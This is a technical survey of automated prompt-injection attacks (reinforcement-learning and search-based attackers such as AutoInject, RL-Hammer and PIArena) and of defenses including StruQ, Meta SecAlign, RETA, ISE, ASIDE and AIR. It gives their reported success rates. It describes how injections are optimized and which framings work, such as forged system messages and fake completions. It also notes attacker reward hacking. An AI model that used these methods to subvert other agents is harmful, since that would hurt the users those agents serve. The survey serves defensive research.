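GCG and ASTRA change one token at a time, and the text they find rarely reads like language. An attacker can instead have a second language model write the injections, then score each attempt and train the model on the scores. Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, released results from this kind of attack in October 2025 and presented them at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2026. The attack succeeded against StruQ in every case they tested. Against Meta SecAlign, SecAlign's successor, they used a related search that doesn't change the second model's weights, and it succeeded in 96% of cases.

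### How a model learns to write injections

Nasr and colleagues describe most attacks on language models as a loop of four steps:

1. Propose one or more candidate injections.
2. Score each candidate by running the target on it.
3. Select the most promising ones.
4. Update whatever produces the next candidates.

GCG, TAP and human attackers all fit this description and differ mainly in what they update in the last step. GCG updates the suffix, and TAP updates the list of earlier attempts that its attacker model reads. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker model's weights. It needs gradients only from the attacker's own model, so the target only has to supply a score.

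A common update rule is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The attacker model writes $K$ injections for the same case, and each earns a reward $R_i$. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}$$

Suppose the attacker writes four endings for the sales email, and only one makes the model answer "no". If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful ending gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the others get about −0.6. The update makes the attacker more likely to write the successful ending, and less likely to write the other three, the next time this case comes up.

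If all four attempts fail, their rewards are equal and the attacker learns nothing. Almost every early attempt against a well-defended model fails, so these attacks depend on a score that is higher for near misses than for hopeless attempts.

For StruQ, Nasr and colleagues scored attacks by the perplexity of the attacker's target string, which is higher when the target model assigns the string a lower probability. This perplexity equals $\exp(\mathcal{L}/H)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the GCG loss and $H$ is the number of target tokens. The attacker therefore has the same objective as GCG but pursues it by writing sentences. Computing the score requires the target model's token probabilities.

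Their attacker started as a closed model with no safety training, and they gave it the part of each defense's paper that explains the method. In each session, the attacker made five attempts. After each one, it received the target's response and a score, and reasoned about both before trying again. The best of the five scores became the session's score. They ran 32 sessions per case, or 160 attempts, and used GRPO to update the attacker's weights across sessions. By comparison, a standard GCG run uses about 256,000 evaluations.

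### Results against StruQ

Nasr and colleagues kept StruQ's AlpacaFarm tasks and its original payload, which orders the model to print one fixed word. The attacker could add text only at the start of the data. Nasr and colleagues don't report how many cases they tried, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for the 100% success rate.

The example they published imitates a system message in ordinary words, and they say most of the attacker's attempts against the trained defenses did something similar. Text like this contains no reserved tokens, so StruQ's filter has nothing to delete. The model followed the forged message even though the real delimiters still surrounded the data. None of StruQ's training injections posed as a system message.

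The attacker also learned to raise its score without a real injection, by repeating a string many times. Language models tend to continue repeated patterns, so the repetition makes the model more likely to echo the string. Nasr and colleagues call this reward hacking because it exploits that tendency and reveals little about the defense. They checked all their successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases. When the payload is a single word, copying it can look the same as obeying the injection, so tests that require an action, such as sending an email, are more informative.

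### What Meta SecAlign adds

Meta SecAlign gives untrusted data its own role in the chat format, separate from the system and user roles. The software library that builds the model's input inserts the role markers, and Chen and colleagues, who designed the defense, assume that it keeps an attacker's text inside the data role. They test forged delimiters and fake responses, but not an attacker who can insert the real markers.

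They made two changes to SecAlign's training. First, they varied the position of the injections so that the model no longer learns to ignore the last instruction. In the new training set, 45% of examples have a bare injection at the end of the data, 45% have one at the start, and 10% have a fake completion at the end.

The other change is the source of the preferred and rejected answers. SecAlign took them from an existing dataset, where an older OpenAI model had written them. Meta SecAlign generates them with the undefended version of the model being trained. The designers run that model on the developer's question and the clean email to get the preferred answer, and on the injected instruction alone to get the rejected one. The model doesn't need to be able to resist injections to produce either answer.

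Chen and colleagues argue that when a model trains on another model's answers, part of the training goes into imitating that model's style. With varied positions, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct completed 84.5% of AgentDojo's tasks after training on its own answers, 15.5% after training on answers from the older OpenAI model, and 57.7% after training on answers from GPT-5, a stronger model. GPT-5's answers also weakened the defense, raising attack success on InjecAgent from 0.5% to 28.5%. The 84.5% is far above the undefended model's score, but that gain seems specific to this model, which often failed to produce a usable tool call or repeated its calls in a loop before the training.

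Against the 70-billion-parameter version, the success rate of fixed attacks fell from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo, from 53.8% to 0.5% on InjecAgent and from 99.7% to 4.0% on SEP. The designers also tested whether the model could rewrite imperative sentences without carrying them out, which a model that had only learned to skip anything phrased as a command could not do. It succeeded 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model.

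The gain against GCG, a white-box search, was much smaller. GCG succeeded in 47.1% of cases on the 70B model and 20.7% on the 8B model, which is 7 and 8 percentage points lower than against the original SecAlign recipe. With 208 cases, both improvements could be due to chance. The two changes did clearly make the model more useful.

### A search that reads the model's answers

For the 96% result, Nasr and colleagues attacked the 70B version on 80 AgentDojo cases from the Slack, travel and workspace suites. In these cases, an agent uses tools such as email and calendars, and the attacker might want it to send a message to an address they chose.

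The search keeps a pool of earlier injections. In each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads some of them, along with their scores and the target's responses, and writes eight new ones. The search runs the target on each new injection, and another language model grades the result from 1 to 10. The pool keeps the best injections of different lengths and kinds to avoid narrowing to one idea too early. The search makes at most 800 queries per case. The attacker needs to see the target's responses, but not its weights or token probabilities.

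On these cases, AgentDojo's standard hand-written template succeeded 35% of the time against undefended Llama-3.3-70B and 5% against Meta SecAlign. The search succeeded 100% of the time against the undefended model and 96% against Meta SecAlign (77 of 80 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 90% to 99%). Meta SecAlign's training therefore cut the template's success rate by six-sevenths but barely reduced the search's.

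Meta SecAlign did slow the attackers down. The median successful attack took 37 queries against it, compared with 14 against the undefended model. At eight injections per round, 37 queries is about five rounds, which is little protection if the attacker can practice in private. Meta SecAlign's weights are public, so an attacker can run a copy, although they still have to guess the user's request and the agent's tools.

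Nasr and colleagues also combined Meta SecAlign with other defenses. Adding PIGuard, a classifier that screens the data for injections, reduced the search's success rate to 64% and raised the median number of queries to 93. But the combined system completed only 38% of ordinary tasks, compared with 73% for Meta SecAlign alone.

A determined attacker may do even better than 96%. In a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, people attacked 29 scenarios that the search had also tried, some of them protected by Meta SecAlign. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favors the humans because hundreds of them attempted many of the scenarios, and the search ran only once on each.

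### AutoInject and RL-Hammer

The sender of a malicious email usually can't read the agent's output. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) introduces AutoInject, an attack designed for this situation. (Xin Chen is not the Chen who led the work on StruQ and SecAlign.) The attacker learns whether the agent carried out the injected task and, if possible, whether it also completed the user's task. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, writes a suffix to follow a plain instruction. The attacker trains this model with GRPO separately for each case, using at most 260 queries.

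To give failed attempts different scores, AutoInject asks GPT-4o mini whether a new suffix looks more likely to succeed than the best one so far. The reward combines three parts:

$$R = \alpha\, r^{\text{sec}} + \beta\, r^{\text{util}} + \gamma\, r^{\text{pref}}$$

Here $r^{\text{sec}}$ is 1 if the attack succeeds, and $r^{\text{util}}$ is 1 if the agent completes the user's task. $r^{\text{pref}}$ is the probability that GPT-4o mini assigns to the new suffix being the better one. Two failed suffixes might have $r^{\text{pref}}$ scores of 0.3 and 0.6, and that difference is enough for GRPO to train the attacker toward the second.

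Against the 70B version of Meta SecAlign, AutoInject succeeded in 7 of 32 cases (21.88%). Five of AgentDojo's six hand-written templates never succeeded, and the sixth succeeded in one case (3.12%). With so few cases, AutoInject's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 39%. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr chose AgentDojo's hardest tasks for this test, and the model completed only 37.5% of them without an attack.

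Nasr and colleagues used a far more capable model to write the injections, allowed about three times as many queries, tested easier cases and let the attacker see the target's answers, so the difference between 22% and 96% doesn't show that reinforcement learning is weaker than search. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr wrote their own version of the search and gave it the same models and query limit as AutoInject. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, with GPT-5-nano as the target, the search succeeded in 13.9% of cases and AutoInject in 36.6%. When they froze AutoInject's weights but kept the feedback, its success rate fell to 19.4%. Training evidently helps a weak model write injections against a fairly strong target, but it may be less necessary for a model as capable as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

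RL-Hammer, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains one attacker on many tasks and then uses it on new ones. Arman Zharmagambetov and Chuan Guo, two of Meta SecAlign's four designers, also worked on RL-Hammer. According to Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, RL-Hammer overcomes the early run of failures by placing a second, weaker model in the target's environment. This model is easier to fool, so the attacker gets some successes to learn from. Chen and colleagues object that a real attacker can rarely add a model to someone else's system.

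One set of experiments compared RL-Hammer and AutoInject by training both against GPT-5-nano and trying the resulting text on other models. RL-Hammer trained on 114 banking tasks with a limit of 3,900 queries, while AutoInject used five source tasks and at most 260 queries for each string. With one fixed payload across 16 banking tasks, AutoInject's strings succeeded 45.0% of the time on GPT-4o mini, compared with 22.9% for RL-Hammer's. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 1.7% and 0%. An injection trained against one model can therefore work well on another or hardly at all. These experiments did not test Meta SecAlign, but in *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen and colleagues list RL-Hammer among the attacks to which their model remains vulnerable.

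### PIArena's rewriting strategies

An attacker can also avoid the early run of failures by starting from framings that are already plausible. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) collects ten such framings, including a note from the author and a system update. A small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, rewrites the payload in each style and tries several versions. If none works, it revises one version of each style, making the text less conspicuous if the defense detected it and more commanding if the target model ignored it. The attack needs only black-box access and no training.

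PIArena is a platform for running many attacks against many defenses, and Geng and colleagues gave it more realistic payloads than an instruction to print a word. The payloads insert phishing links, advertise products, claim that the user's subscription has expired, or fake a system failure. A language model tailors each one to the user's request and the surrounding document. Geng and colleagues tested eight defenses, including Meta SecAlign (also called SecAlign++), and the strategy attack got past many of them.

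They also identified a kind of attack that needs no instruction. If the user asks a question about a document, an attacker who wants a different answer can put a false statement in the document. Even a model that ignores every instruction in the data will still repeat the falsehood, because its task is to answer from the data.

### Do defenses train on too few kinds of attack?

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces these failures partly to the training data. StruQ and SecAlign build their training injections from a few templates, so the model learns to reject little beyond those forms. An attacker who rewords the payload in an unfamiliar way then gets through. Nasr and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from research on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks failed against new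 ones. Those classifiers gained real robustness only when the attacks were optimized during training.

The obvious remedy is to have an automated attacker write the training examples. He and colleagues tried this with RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, but RL-Hammer kept producing variations on two templates. An attacker rewarded only for success earns nothing extra for finding another method once one works. After the training, their version of the genetic search still succeeded in 16 of 40 cases, compared with 23 against the undefended model. The success rate of one family of hand-written attacks that was missing from the training rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

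The paper's own defense, RETA, therefore also rewards the attacker for variety. A language model summarizes the strategy behind each injection, and the attacker gets a higher reward if that strategy isn't already covered by a growing dictionary of earlier ones. RETA then trains the defended model on the successful injections. Before each tool call, that model must write out whether the call follows from the user's request.

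He and colleagues tested these components on Qwen3-4B with the genetic search:

| Training | Genetic search succeeded | Average for five unseen templates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 of 40 | 33.3% |
| Fixed templates only | 20 of 40 | 26.0% |
| Varied, automatically written attacks | 7 of 40 | 4.19% |
| The same, with reasoning and separate rewards (RETA) | 3 of 40 | 2.90% |

The fall from 20 cases to 7 is good evidence that more varied training attacks help. The further fall from 7 to 3 could be due to chance.

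Meta SecAlign's results fit the explanation less well. It trains on only two forms of attack, yet attacks using the same five unseen templates succeeded against it only 3.52% of the time, compared with 26.0% for the model that He and colleagues trained on fixed templates from the same base model. They list six templates in their fixed set, so the number of templates can't explain the difference. The training method must matter too, perhaps because SecAlign's method also teaches the model which answer to avoid.

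The explanation also barely applies to GCG, whose suffixes are mostly unreadable and don't present the payload in any recognizable way. A wider range of framings therefore might not protect against them. This question remains open because He and colleagues tested RETA only with black-box attacks.

The explanation also doesn't account for all of RETA's own failures. In some, the model wrote that the injected task was untrusted and then called the tool that carried it out. The model had correctly identified the injection but failed to act on that judgment, so a perfect mark on the data would not have prevented these failures.

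He and colleagues also ran six adaptive attacks on Meta SecAlign, including RL-Hammer, AutoInject and PIArena's strategy attack. The average success rates were much lower than the 96% that Nasr and colleagues found. The table compares these results with the earlier ones.

| Attack on Meta SecAlign | Model | Cases | Undefended | Meta SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (Chen and colleagues) | 8B | 208 | 87.0% | 20.7% |
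| GCG (Chen and colleagues) | 70B | 208 | 98.1% | 47.1% |
| Search (Nasr and colleagues) | 70B | 80 | 100% | 96% |
| AutoInject (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr) | 70B | 32 | not reported | 21.88% |
| Average of six attacks (He and colleagues) | 4B | 40 | 32.1% | 12.5% |
| Average of six attacks (He and colleagues) | 8B | 40 | 14.2% | 5.0% |

The GCG rows use the payload that prints a word, and the others require tool calls. He et al. report an average over six attacks, but an attacker would use whichever works best. Their undefended models were also hard to attack. On the 8B model, the six attacks succeeded only 14.2% of the time, even though He et al. had picked cases in which a simple template worked. Either their attacks were much weaker than the search by Nasr et al., or small models often fail to complete the attacker's task even when they follow the injected instruction. Either way, the 5.0%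 is poor evidence that Meta SecAlign protects small models well.

The results in the same table weaken the claim that RETA is a large improvement. On the 4B model, RETA reduced the average attack success rate from 12.5% to 2.92%, or from 30 successes to 7 in 240 attempts. On the 8B model, it reduced the average from 5.0% to 3.75%, which is three fewer successes. On the 4B model, RETA also completed the user's task less often than Meta SecAlign during an adaptive attack, in 55.8% of attempts compared with 69.2%.

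### Closed models with marked roles

Commercial chat formats also label each message by role, and some companies train their models to give tool output the least authority. OpenAI calls its version of this training the instruction hierarchy and has used it on several models, including GPT-4o mini. In their 2025 evaluation of StruQ and SecAlign, Jia and colleagues also attacked GPT-4o mini and measured attack success values of 0.68 and 0.75, which means the model usually carried out the injected task.

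Later models resist some attacks much better. Chen and colleagues used static attacks to compare four closed models with the 70B version of Meta SecAlign, passing the injections to the closed models through the tool role.

| Model | SEP | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 22.7% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.9% | 0.1% | 27.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.6% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
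| Meta SecAlign 70B | 4.0% | 0.5% | 1.9% |

GPT-5 almost never carried out an injected action on AgentDojo, yet it followed more than half of the injections on SEP. Both tests put the injection in the tool role, so the role marker can't explain the difference. SEP's injections are mostly harmless extra tasks, while AgentDojo's are meant to make an agent do something its user wouldn't want. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 to refuse suspicious actions without training it to ignore every instruction in the data.

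Adaptive attacks were also far more successful than static ones on closed models. When Nasr and colleagues attacked GPT-5 Mini on their 80 AgentDojo cases, the static template never worked, but the search succeeded 75% of the time, with a median of 58 queries. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the template succeeded 30% of the time and the search 100%, with a median of 13 queries. On all 949 AgentDojo cases, AutoInject succeeded 58.0% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.6% for the best hand-written template, and 11.5% on GPT-5-nano, compared with 1.6%. In 2026, Geng and colleagues still found high attack success rates on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

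None of these figures isolates the effect of the marking, because outsiders can't remove the role markers from a closed model, undo the training that goes with them, or see what else the company has added. For example, AutoInject succeeded in 12.6% of 144 banking cases against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Chen, Zhang and Tramèr reached the model through a service that ran Amazon's guardrails in front of it, and they think the guardrails probably explain the low rate.

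## Segment and rotated embeddings under optimized attack

Researchers can directly test how much marking contributes to a defense when the model is open, and several groups have compared reserved tokens with designs that mark every token of the data. Two of these designs, Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE) and ASIDE, change a token's vector only as it enters the model, while Augmented Intermediate Representations (AIR) adds a vector at every layer. The application sets the mark in each design, so nothing an attacker types can change it.

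GCG still works against marked tokens. In the only published comparison to test it on these designs, it succeeded in 4% to 48% of cases against ISE and 2% to 23% against AIR, depending on the model and training. The ASIDE paper reports no results for optimized attacks.

### Adding a vector

Tong Wu and colleagues, who introduced ISE in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, argue that the signal from reserved tokens is likely to fade in a long document. ISE gives every token a segment number $h_m$, which is 0 for the system prompt, 1 for the user's message, 2 for data and 3 for the model's own output. The model looks up one vector for the token $x_m$ and another for its segment, and adds them:

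$$e_m = E^{\text{Tok}}[x_m] + E^{\text{Seg}}[h_m]$$

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the word "answer" had the embedding (3, 1). If the vector for data were (0.5, −2), the same word in an email would enter the model as (3.5, −1), and every other word in the email would shift by the same amount. With 4,096 numbers per embedding, the four segment vectors add 16,384 parameters to a model with billions. Training adjusts them along with the rest of the model.

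Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, suspected that a signal added only at the input weakens as the layers transform each token. AIR therefore has a separate table of vectors, $S_j$, for every layer $j$. If $x_{ij}$ is the vector for token $i$ when it reaches layer $j$, and $k_i$ is the token's privilege level, the layer receives

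$$x'_{ij} = x_{ij} + S_j[k_i]$$

AIR adds a data vector to the word "answer" in the email before each layer and after the final one, using a different vector each time. It has three levels, for instructions, data and the model's response. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, this takes 33 × 3 × 4,096 = 405,504 extra parameters, or about 0.005% of the model. Kariyappa and Suh compare the change to an earlier one in how models learn word order. Early models added position information only at the input, while many newer ones apply it in every layer.

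### Rotating the embedding

ASIDE splits each data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and turns every pair by the same angle $\theta$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_1' \\ x_2' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Zverev and colleagues chose a rotation of 90 degrees, which swaps the two numbers and changes one sign, so $(x_1, x_2)$ becomes $(-x_2, x_1)$. The embedding (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The two vectors have the same length and are perpendicular, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. If "reply" had the embedding (4, 1), it would become (−1, 4), and the distance between the two words would still be 1. Words in the data therefore keep their relations to one another but move away from the same words in the instruction.

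The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters. The rest of the model learns to read rotated tokens through ordinary fine-tuning. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* traces prompt injection to the shared embedding and cites ASIDE as the kind of design its result suggests.

Zverev and colleagues tried eight rotation angles on Qwen3-8B and measured separation with the SEP benchmark. The separation score is the share of extra instructions that a model ignores in the data, counting only those it follows in the instruction channel. The score peaked at 71.4% at 90 degrees, compared with 45.3% for a model with reserved tokens.

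### What an attacker can no longer forge

If an email contains an exact copy of the developer's delimiter, ASIDE rotates the copy along with the rest of the email, so the model receives a different vector than it does for the real delimiter. A gap in the delimiter filter therefore matters less for ASIDE than for StruQ.

Look-alike delimiters should also become harder to find. Against reserved tokens, the attacker looks for an ordinary token $v$ whose embedding is close to that of the delimiter $t$. With ISE, $v$ must make up for the difference between the two segment vectors, and with ASIDE it must be close to the delimiter after the rotation $R$:

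$$\text{ISE: } E(v) \approx E(t) + s_{\text{instr}} - s_{\text{data}} \qquad\qquad \text{ASIDE: } E(v) \approx R^{-1}E(t)$$

There is no particular reason for a vocabulary entry to lie near either point. Neither design's paper reports such a search.

A token that keeps its data mark can still influence the model, and two experiments suggest how much the models rely on the mark. Wu and colleagues gave the data the user's segment vector in three versions of Llama-3-8B, then placed a plain injection in the data.

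| Training set | No ISE | ISE, correct label | ISE, data labelled as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 35.6% | 17.8% | 23.6% |
| The same, plus conversations that stress the system prompt | 38.5% | 22.1% | 28.4% |
| The same, plus examples of attacks | 16.3% | 13.0% | 23.1% |

The wrong label raised the attack success rate by 6 to 10 percentage points. But in the first two rows, the model with the wrong label still resisted attacks better than the model without ISE, so much of the improvement must have come from something other than the label on the injected text. This may be because only about 10,000 of the 200,000 ordinary conversations had a separate data part, so the model had seen a lot of data under the user's label.

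When Zverev and colleagues gave only the injected instruction's tokens ordinary embeddings instead of rotated ones, the ASIDE model carried out the instruction almost twice as often. The rotation therefore causes some of the model's resistance to injection.

### Why gradient search still works

The attacker still chooses the words, and a gradient passes through an addition or a rotation without difficulty. GCG starts by estimating how the loss would change if one token replaced another. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the marked vector of a token $v$, and let $v'$ be a possible replacement. With ISE, the same segment vector is added to both tokens and cancels out:

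$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx g \cdot \big(E(v') - E(v)\big)$$

This is the formula for an unmarked model. AIR's later vectors depend on the channel and not on the word, so they also stay the same when the attacker swaps a token. ASIDE's rotation can be moved from the embeddings to the gradient:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx g \cdot R\big(E(v') - E(v)\big) = \big(R^{\top}g\big) \cdot \big(E(v') - E(v)\big)$$

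Suppose the attacker considers replacing "answer", which enters the model as (−1, 3), with a word whose ordinary embedding is (1, 2). That word enters as (−2, 1), so the input changes by (−1, −2). If the gradient is (1, 1), the estimated change in the loss is −3. Turning the gradient back by 90 degrees gives (1, −1), and its dot product with the change in the ordinary embeddings, (−2, 1), is also −3. Standard software turns the gradient back automatically. GCG then runs the marked model on each candidate, so the exact loss it compares includes any effect of the mark. Black-box searches such as TAP need no change.

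*Origin Is All You Need* (2026), which introduces a later design based on origin labels, argues that such labels give the attacker no gradient that could change a token's origin. This is correct, but GCG only looks for text that makes the target output likely, and it can succeed while every token of that text is still marked as data.

Marking could still make the search harder, because the training may leave fewer working strings or make them more difficult to find, but only experiments can show how much harder.

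### ISE against hand-written attacks

Wu and colleagues tested ISE on Llama-2-13B with StruQ's 208 cases and its payload, an instruction to output one fixed word. They trained the model once on clean examples and once on StruQ's mix of clean examples and attacks. They also tried ISE with both typed headings and reserved tokens as delimiters. The table gives attack success rates.

| Training and attack | Headings | Headings and ISE | Reserved tokens | Reserved tokens and ISE |
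|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: average of 17 attacks | 75.3% | 75.5% | 75.2% | 49.0% |
| Clean: fake completion, real format | 95.2% | 94.7% | 92.8% | 59.6% |
| With attacks: average of 17 attacks | 10.0% | 5.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| With attacks: fake completion, real format | 29.8% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% |
| With attacks: injection at start and end, average of 4 | 19.5% | 16.6% | 17.1% | 9.7% |

After clean training, neither ISE nor reserved tokens helped on their own, but together they cut the average attack success rate by about a third. This is strange if the model can already identify each token's channel from the segment vector. Wu and colleagues recommend using both but don't explain the result.

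In models trained on attacks, reserved tokens alone stopped nearly all injections, so adding ISE helped little. It helped mainly when the injection appeared at both the start and the end of the data, an arrangement the training set did not include. Even with ISE, a plain injection placed this way succeeded 23.6% of the time, compared with 32.2% for reserved tokens alone.

In the paper's one search for injections, GPT-4o repeatedly revised its own injections to make the target model print the word. Other researchers had developed this method for jailbreaks. The targets were versions of Llama-3-8B trained on the same three sets as in the relabelling experiment, and the baseline used Llama-3-8B's own reserved chat tokens.

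| Training set | Reserved tokens | Reserved tokens and ISE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| The same, plus conversations that stress the system prompt | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| The same, plus examples of attacks | 34.6% | 30.3% |

ISE clearly helped in the first two rows. The last gap is nine cases out of 208 and could be due to chance. The paper doesn't report how many revisions GPT-4o made, but even the best version failed in almost a third of cases against an attack that needed no gradients.

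Adaptive jailbreaks succeeded on 96% to 100% of 50 harmful requests, with or without ISE. Wu and colleagues expected this, since they had not trained the models to resist jailbreaks. The mark can't help much against jailbreaks anyway, because the user is the attacker and the harmful request is correctly labelled as the user's.

### ASIDE without attacks in the training

Zverev and colleagues left attacks out of the training to see what the rotation achieves by itself. They fine-tuned three versions of each of six base models (7 to 13 billion parameters) on ordinary instruction data. One version used reserved tokens and a prompt that explains which part is data, one used ISE, and one used ASIDE. The test attacks were all fixed and hand-written. The table shows success rates averaged over the six models. The ISE averages were calculated for this report from the paper's individual results.

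| Test | Reserved tokens | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, program code | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| StruQ's cases, injection at the end | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| StruQ's cases, injection at start and end | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |

ASIDE did best on average in every test. The paper describes ISE as slightly better than reserved tokens in the last test, but ISE did worse in the paper's own figures, mostly because of its results on Mistral.

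The averages hide large differences between models. With the injection at the end, ASIDE reduced the success rate from 47.0% to 8.1% on Qwen3-8B and from 33.4% to 9.6% on Mistral-7B. On Llama-3.1-8B it fell only from 43.3% to 41.3%, and on Llama-2-7B from 44.3% to 43.7%. The Qwen3 result is less certain than it looks, because the rate for reserved tokens had a standard deviation of 29 points over three runs. The share of extra instructions that Mistral followed in the instruction channel, where it should obey them, fell from 45.0% to 25.3%, which may explain some of its resistance to injection. Zverev and colleagues think this measure is unreliable for Mistral, because Mistral's AlpacaEval score rose slightly.

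Fake completions in the application's real format were still the strongest hand-written attack. The paper's averages imply the following success rates for injections at the end of the data.

| Model | Reserved tokens | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| Llama-2-13B | 97% | 99% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 100% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 99% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B | 41% | 97% | 23% |

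An attacker who can search for new attacks will do at least as well as the best fixed attack, so these rates are a lower bound on what an optimizer could achieve. They are much higher than StruQ's, but StruQ's training includes fake completions, and no one has published results for ASIDE with that training added.

Fake completions succeeded against ISE in 60% of cases in the original paper and 99% in the rerun, although both groups trained Llama-2-13B on a clean version of the Alpaca data. The rerun used a newer set of answers, a different prompt format and its own search for training settings, any of which could explain the gap. The 99% is close to the rate Wu and colleagues measured for ISE without reserved tokens.

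Zverev and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell instruction tokens from data tokens using the model's internal vectors. With ISE, the classifier was always right at the first layer, but in later layers its accuracy fell to about the level of a model with reserved tokens. With ASIDE, accuracy stayed higher throughout. This supports the suspicion behind AIR that an added vector fades. A model can also receive a mark that a classifier reads perfectly and still follow instructions in the data, as ISE models did with nearly every fake completion.

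A second classifier looked for signs that the Llama-3.1-8B model was treating a token as part of an instruction. With reserved tokens, it found these signs on 39% of the tokens in injected commands, compared with 15% with ASIDE. An attacker could run a search to raise that share, but the ASIDE experiments don't show how easily it would succeed.

### GCG against delimiters, ISE and AIR

Kariyappa and Suh ran the only known published GCG comparison of these marks. They taught three base models to follow instructions, then trained them on attacks using either supervised training, as in StruQ, or preference training, as in SecAlign. The delimiter, ISE and AIR models all went through the same procedure, so the comparison comes closer than most to isolating the mark's effect.

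The training attacks were bare instructions and requests to ignore the developer. On the 208 AlpacaFarm cases, no hand-written attack succeeded more than 1% of the time on any marked model. This is weak evidence about the effect of marking, since the same attacks succeeded in at most 3.8% of cases on models with neither a mark nor training on attacks.

The differences were much larger under GCG. The attacker optimized 100 tokens placed before the payload, for 50 steps against models with supervised training and 200 steps against those with preference training. Kariyappa and Suh calculated these success rates from the probability the model gave to the target phrase.

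| Model and training | Delimiters | ISE | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, supervised | 38% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, preference | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 88% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, preference | 32% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 77% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preference | 13% | 4% | 2.8% |

Without a mark or training on attacks, the rates were 77.5% on Llama-3.2-3B and 99.5% on the other two models. AIR had the lowest rate in all six rows. Kariyappa and Suh report that its advantage over the next best mark was 1.6 to 9.2 times, although the printed figures for the last row work out to only 1.4 times.

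Kariyappa and Suh see a steady improvement from delimiters to ISE to AIR, and the results for two of the models fit that pattern. On Llama-3.2-3B, however, ISE did worse than delimiters with both kinds of training, and the 17.5-point gap with preference training is too large to be explained by chance variation between cases. ISE may depend on training settings that suit some models better than others. On Qwen, the vectors AIR added were at first too small compared with the model's own internal vectors to have much effect. Kariyappa and Suh made the starting values five times larger for both AIR and ISE on that model, but lacked the computing power to tune them further.

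AIR also learns 33 tables instead of the one in ISE. No experiment varied the number of layers that receive a vector, so it isn't clear whether every layer needs one or whether a single well-chosen later layer would be enough. Usefulness fell little except on Llama-3.1-8B with supervised training, where AIR's AlpacaEval score dropped by 4.2%.

The search optimized 100 tokens instead of the usual 20 and put them before the payload, where extra tokens greatly helped Pandya and colleagues attack SecAlign. But it ran for only 50 to 200 steps instead of the usual 500, and the attacker's loss kept falling as the search went on. The models with supervised training faced the shortest search, so their attack success rates in particular are probably too low. The runs may have been short because each case took about 30 minutes on one GPU, or roughly 100 GPU-hours for the whole test set.

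The attack, GCG with momentum, was also not designed for AIR. It carries information from earlier gradients into the next step but keeps GCG's usual loss. ASTRA's attention loss and Checkpoint-GCG's intermediate starting points do not require an unmarked embedding, so both could in principle be used against AIR. Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge that more advanced attacks might succeed and that AIR offers no formal guarantee.

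### Comparisons by later designers

The AIR experiments are an outside test of ISE, but the designers of a competing method ran them and chose the settings. No independent adaptive test of ASIDE or AIR is known as of October 2026. The lack of such tests isn't evidence that either method is robust, since SecAlign also looked nearly immune until other researchers attacked it.

*Semantic Overlays* (2026) compares a later defense, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, with ISE and ASIDE on 165 attacks from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players try to make a model grant them access. On Llama-3.1-8B, the overlay reduced the attack success rate from 50.9% to 8.5%, while ASIDE had reduced it from 49.9% to 36.6%. The ISE and ASIDE figures come from the ASIDE paper, so the comparison does not test either design against a new attack.

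Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, trained gpt-oss-20b with ASIDE. Three of them had also worked on ASIDE, so the team knew the method well but was not independent of it. They tried several ways of adapting it to the model and kept the one with the best balance of security and usefulness. The resulting model could hardly call tools, and it completed about 10% of the tasks on AgentDojo and almost none on three other agent benchmarks.

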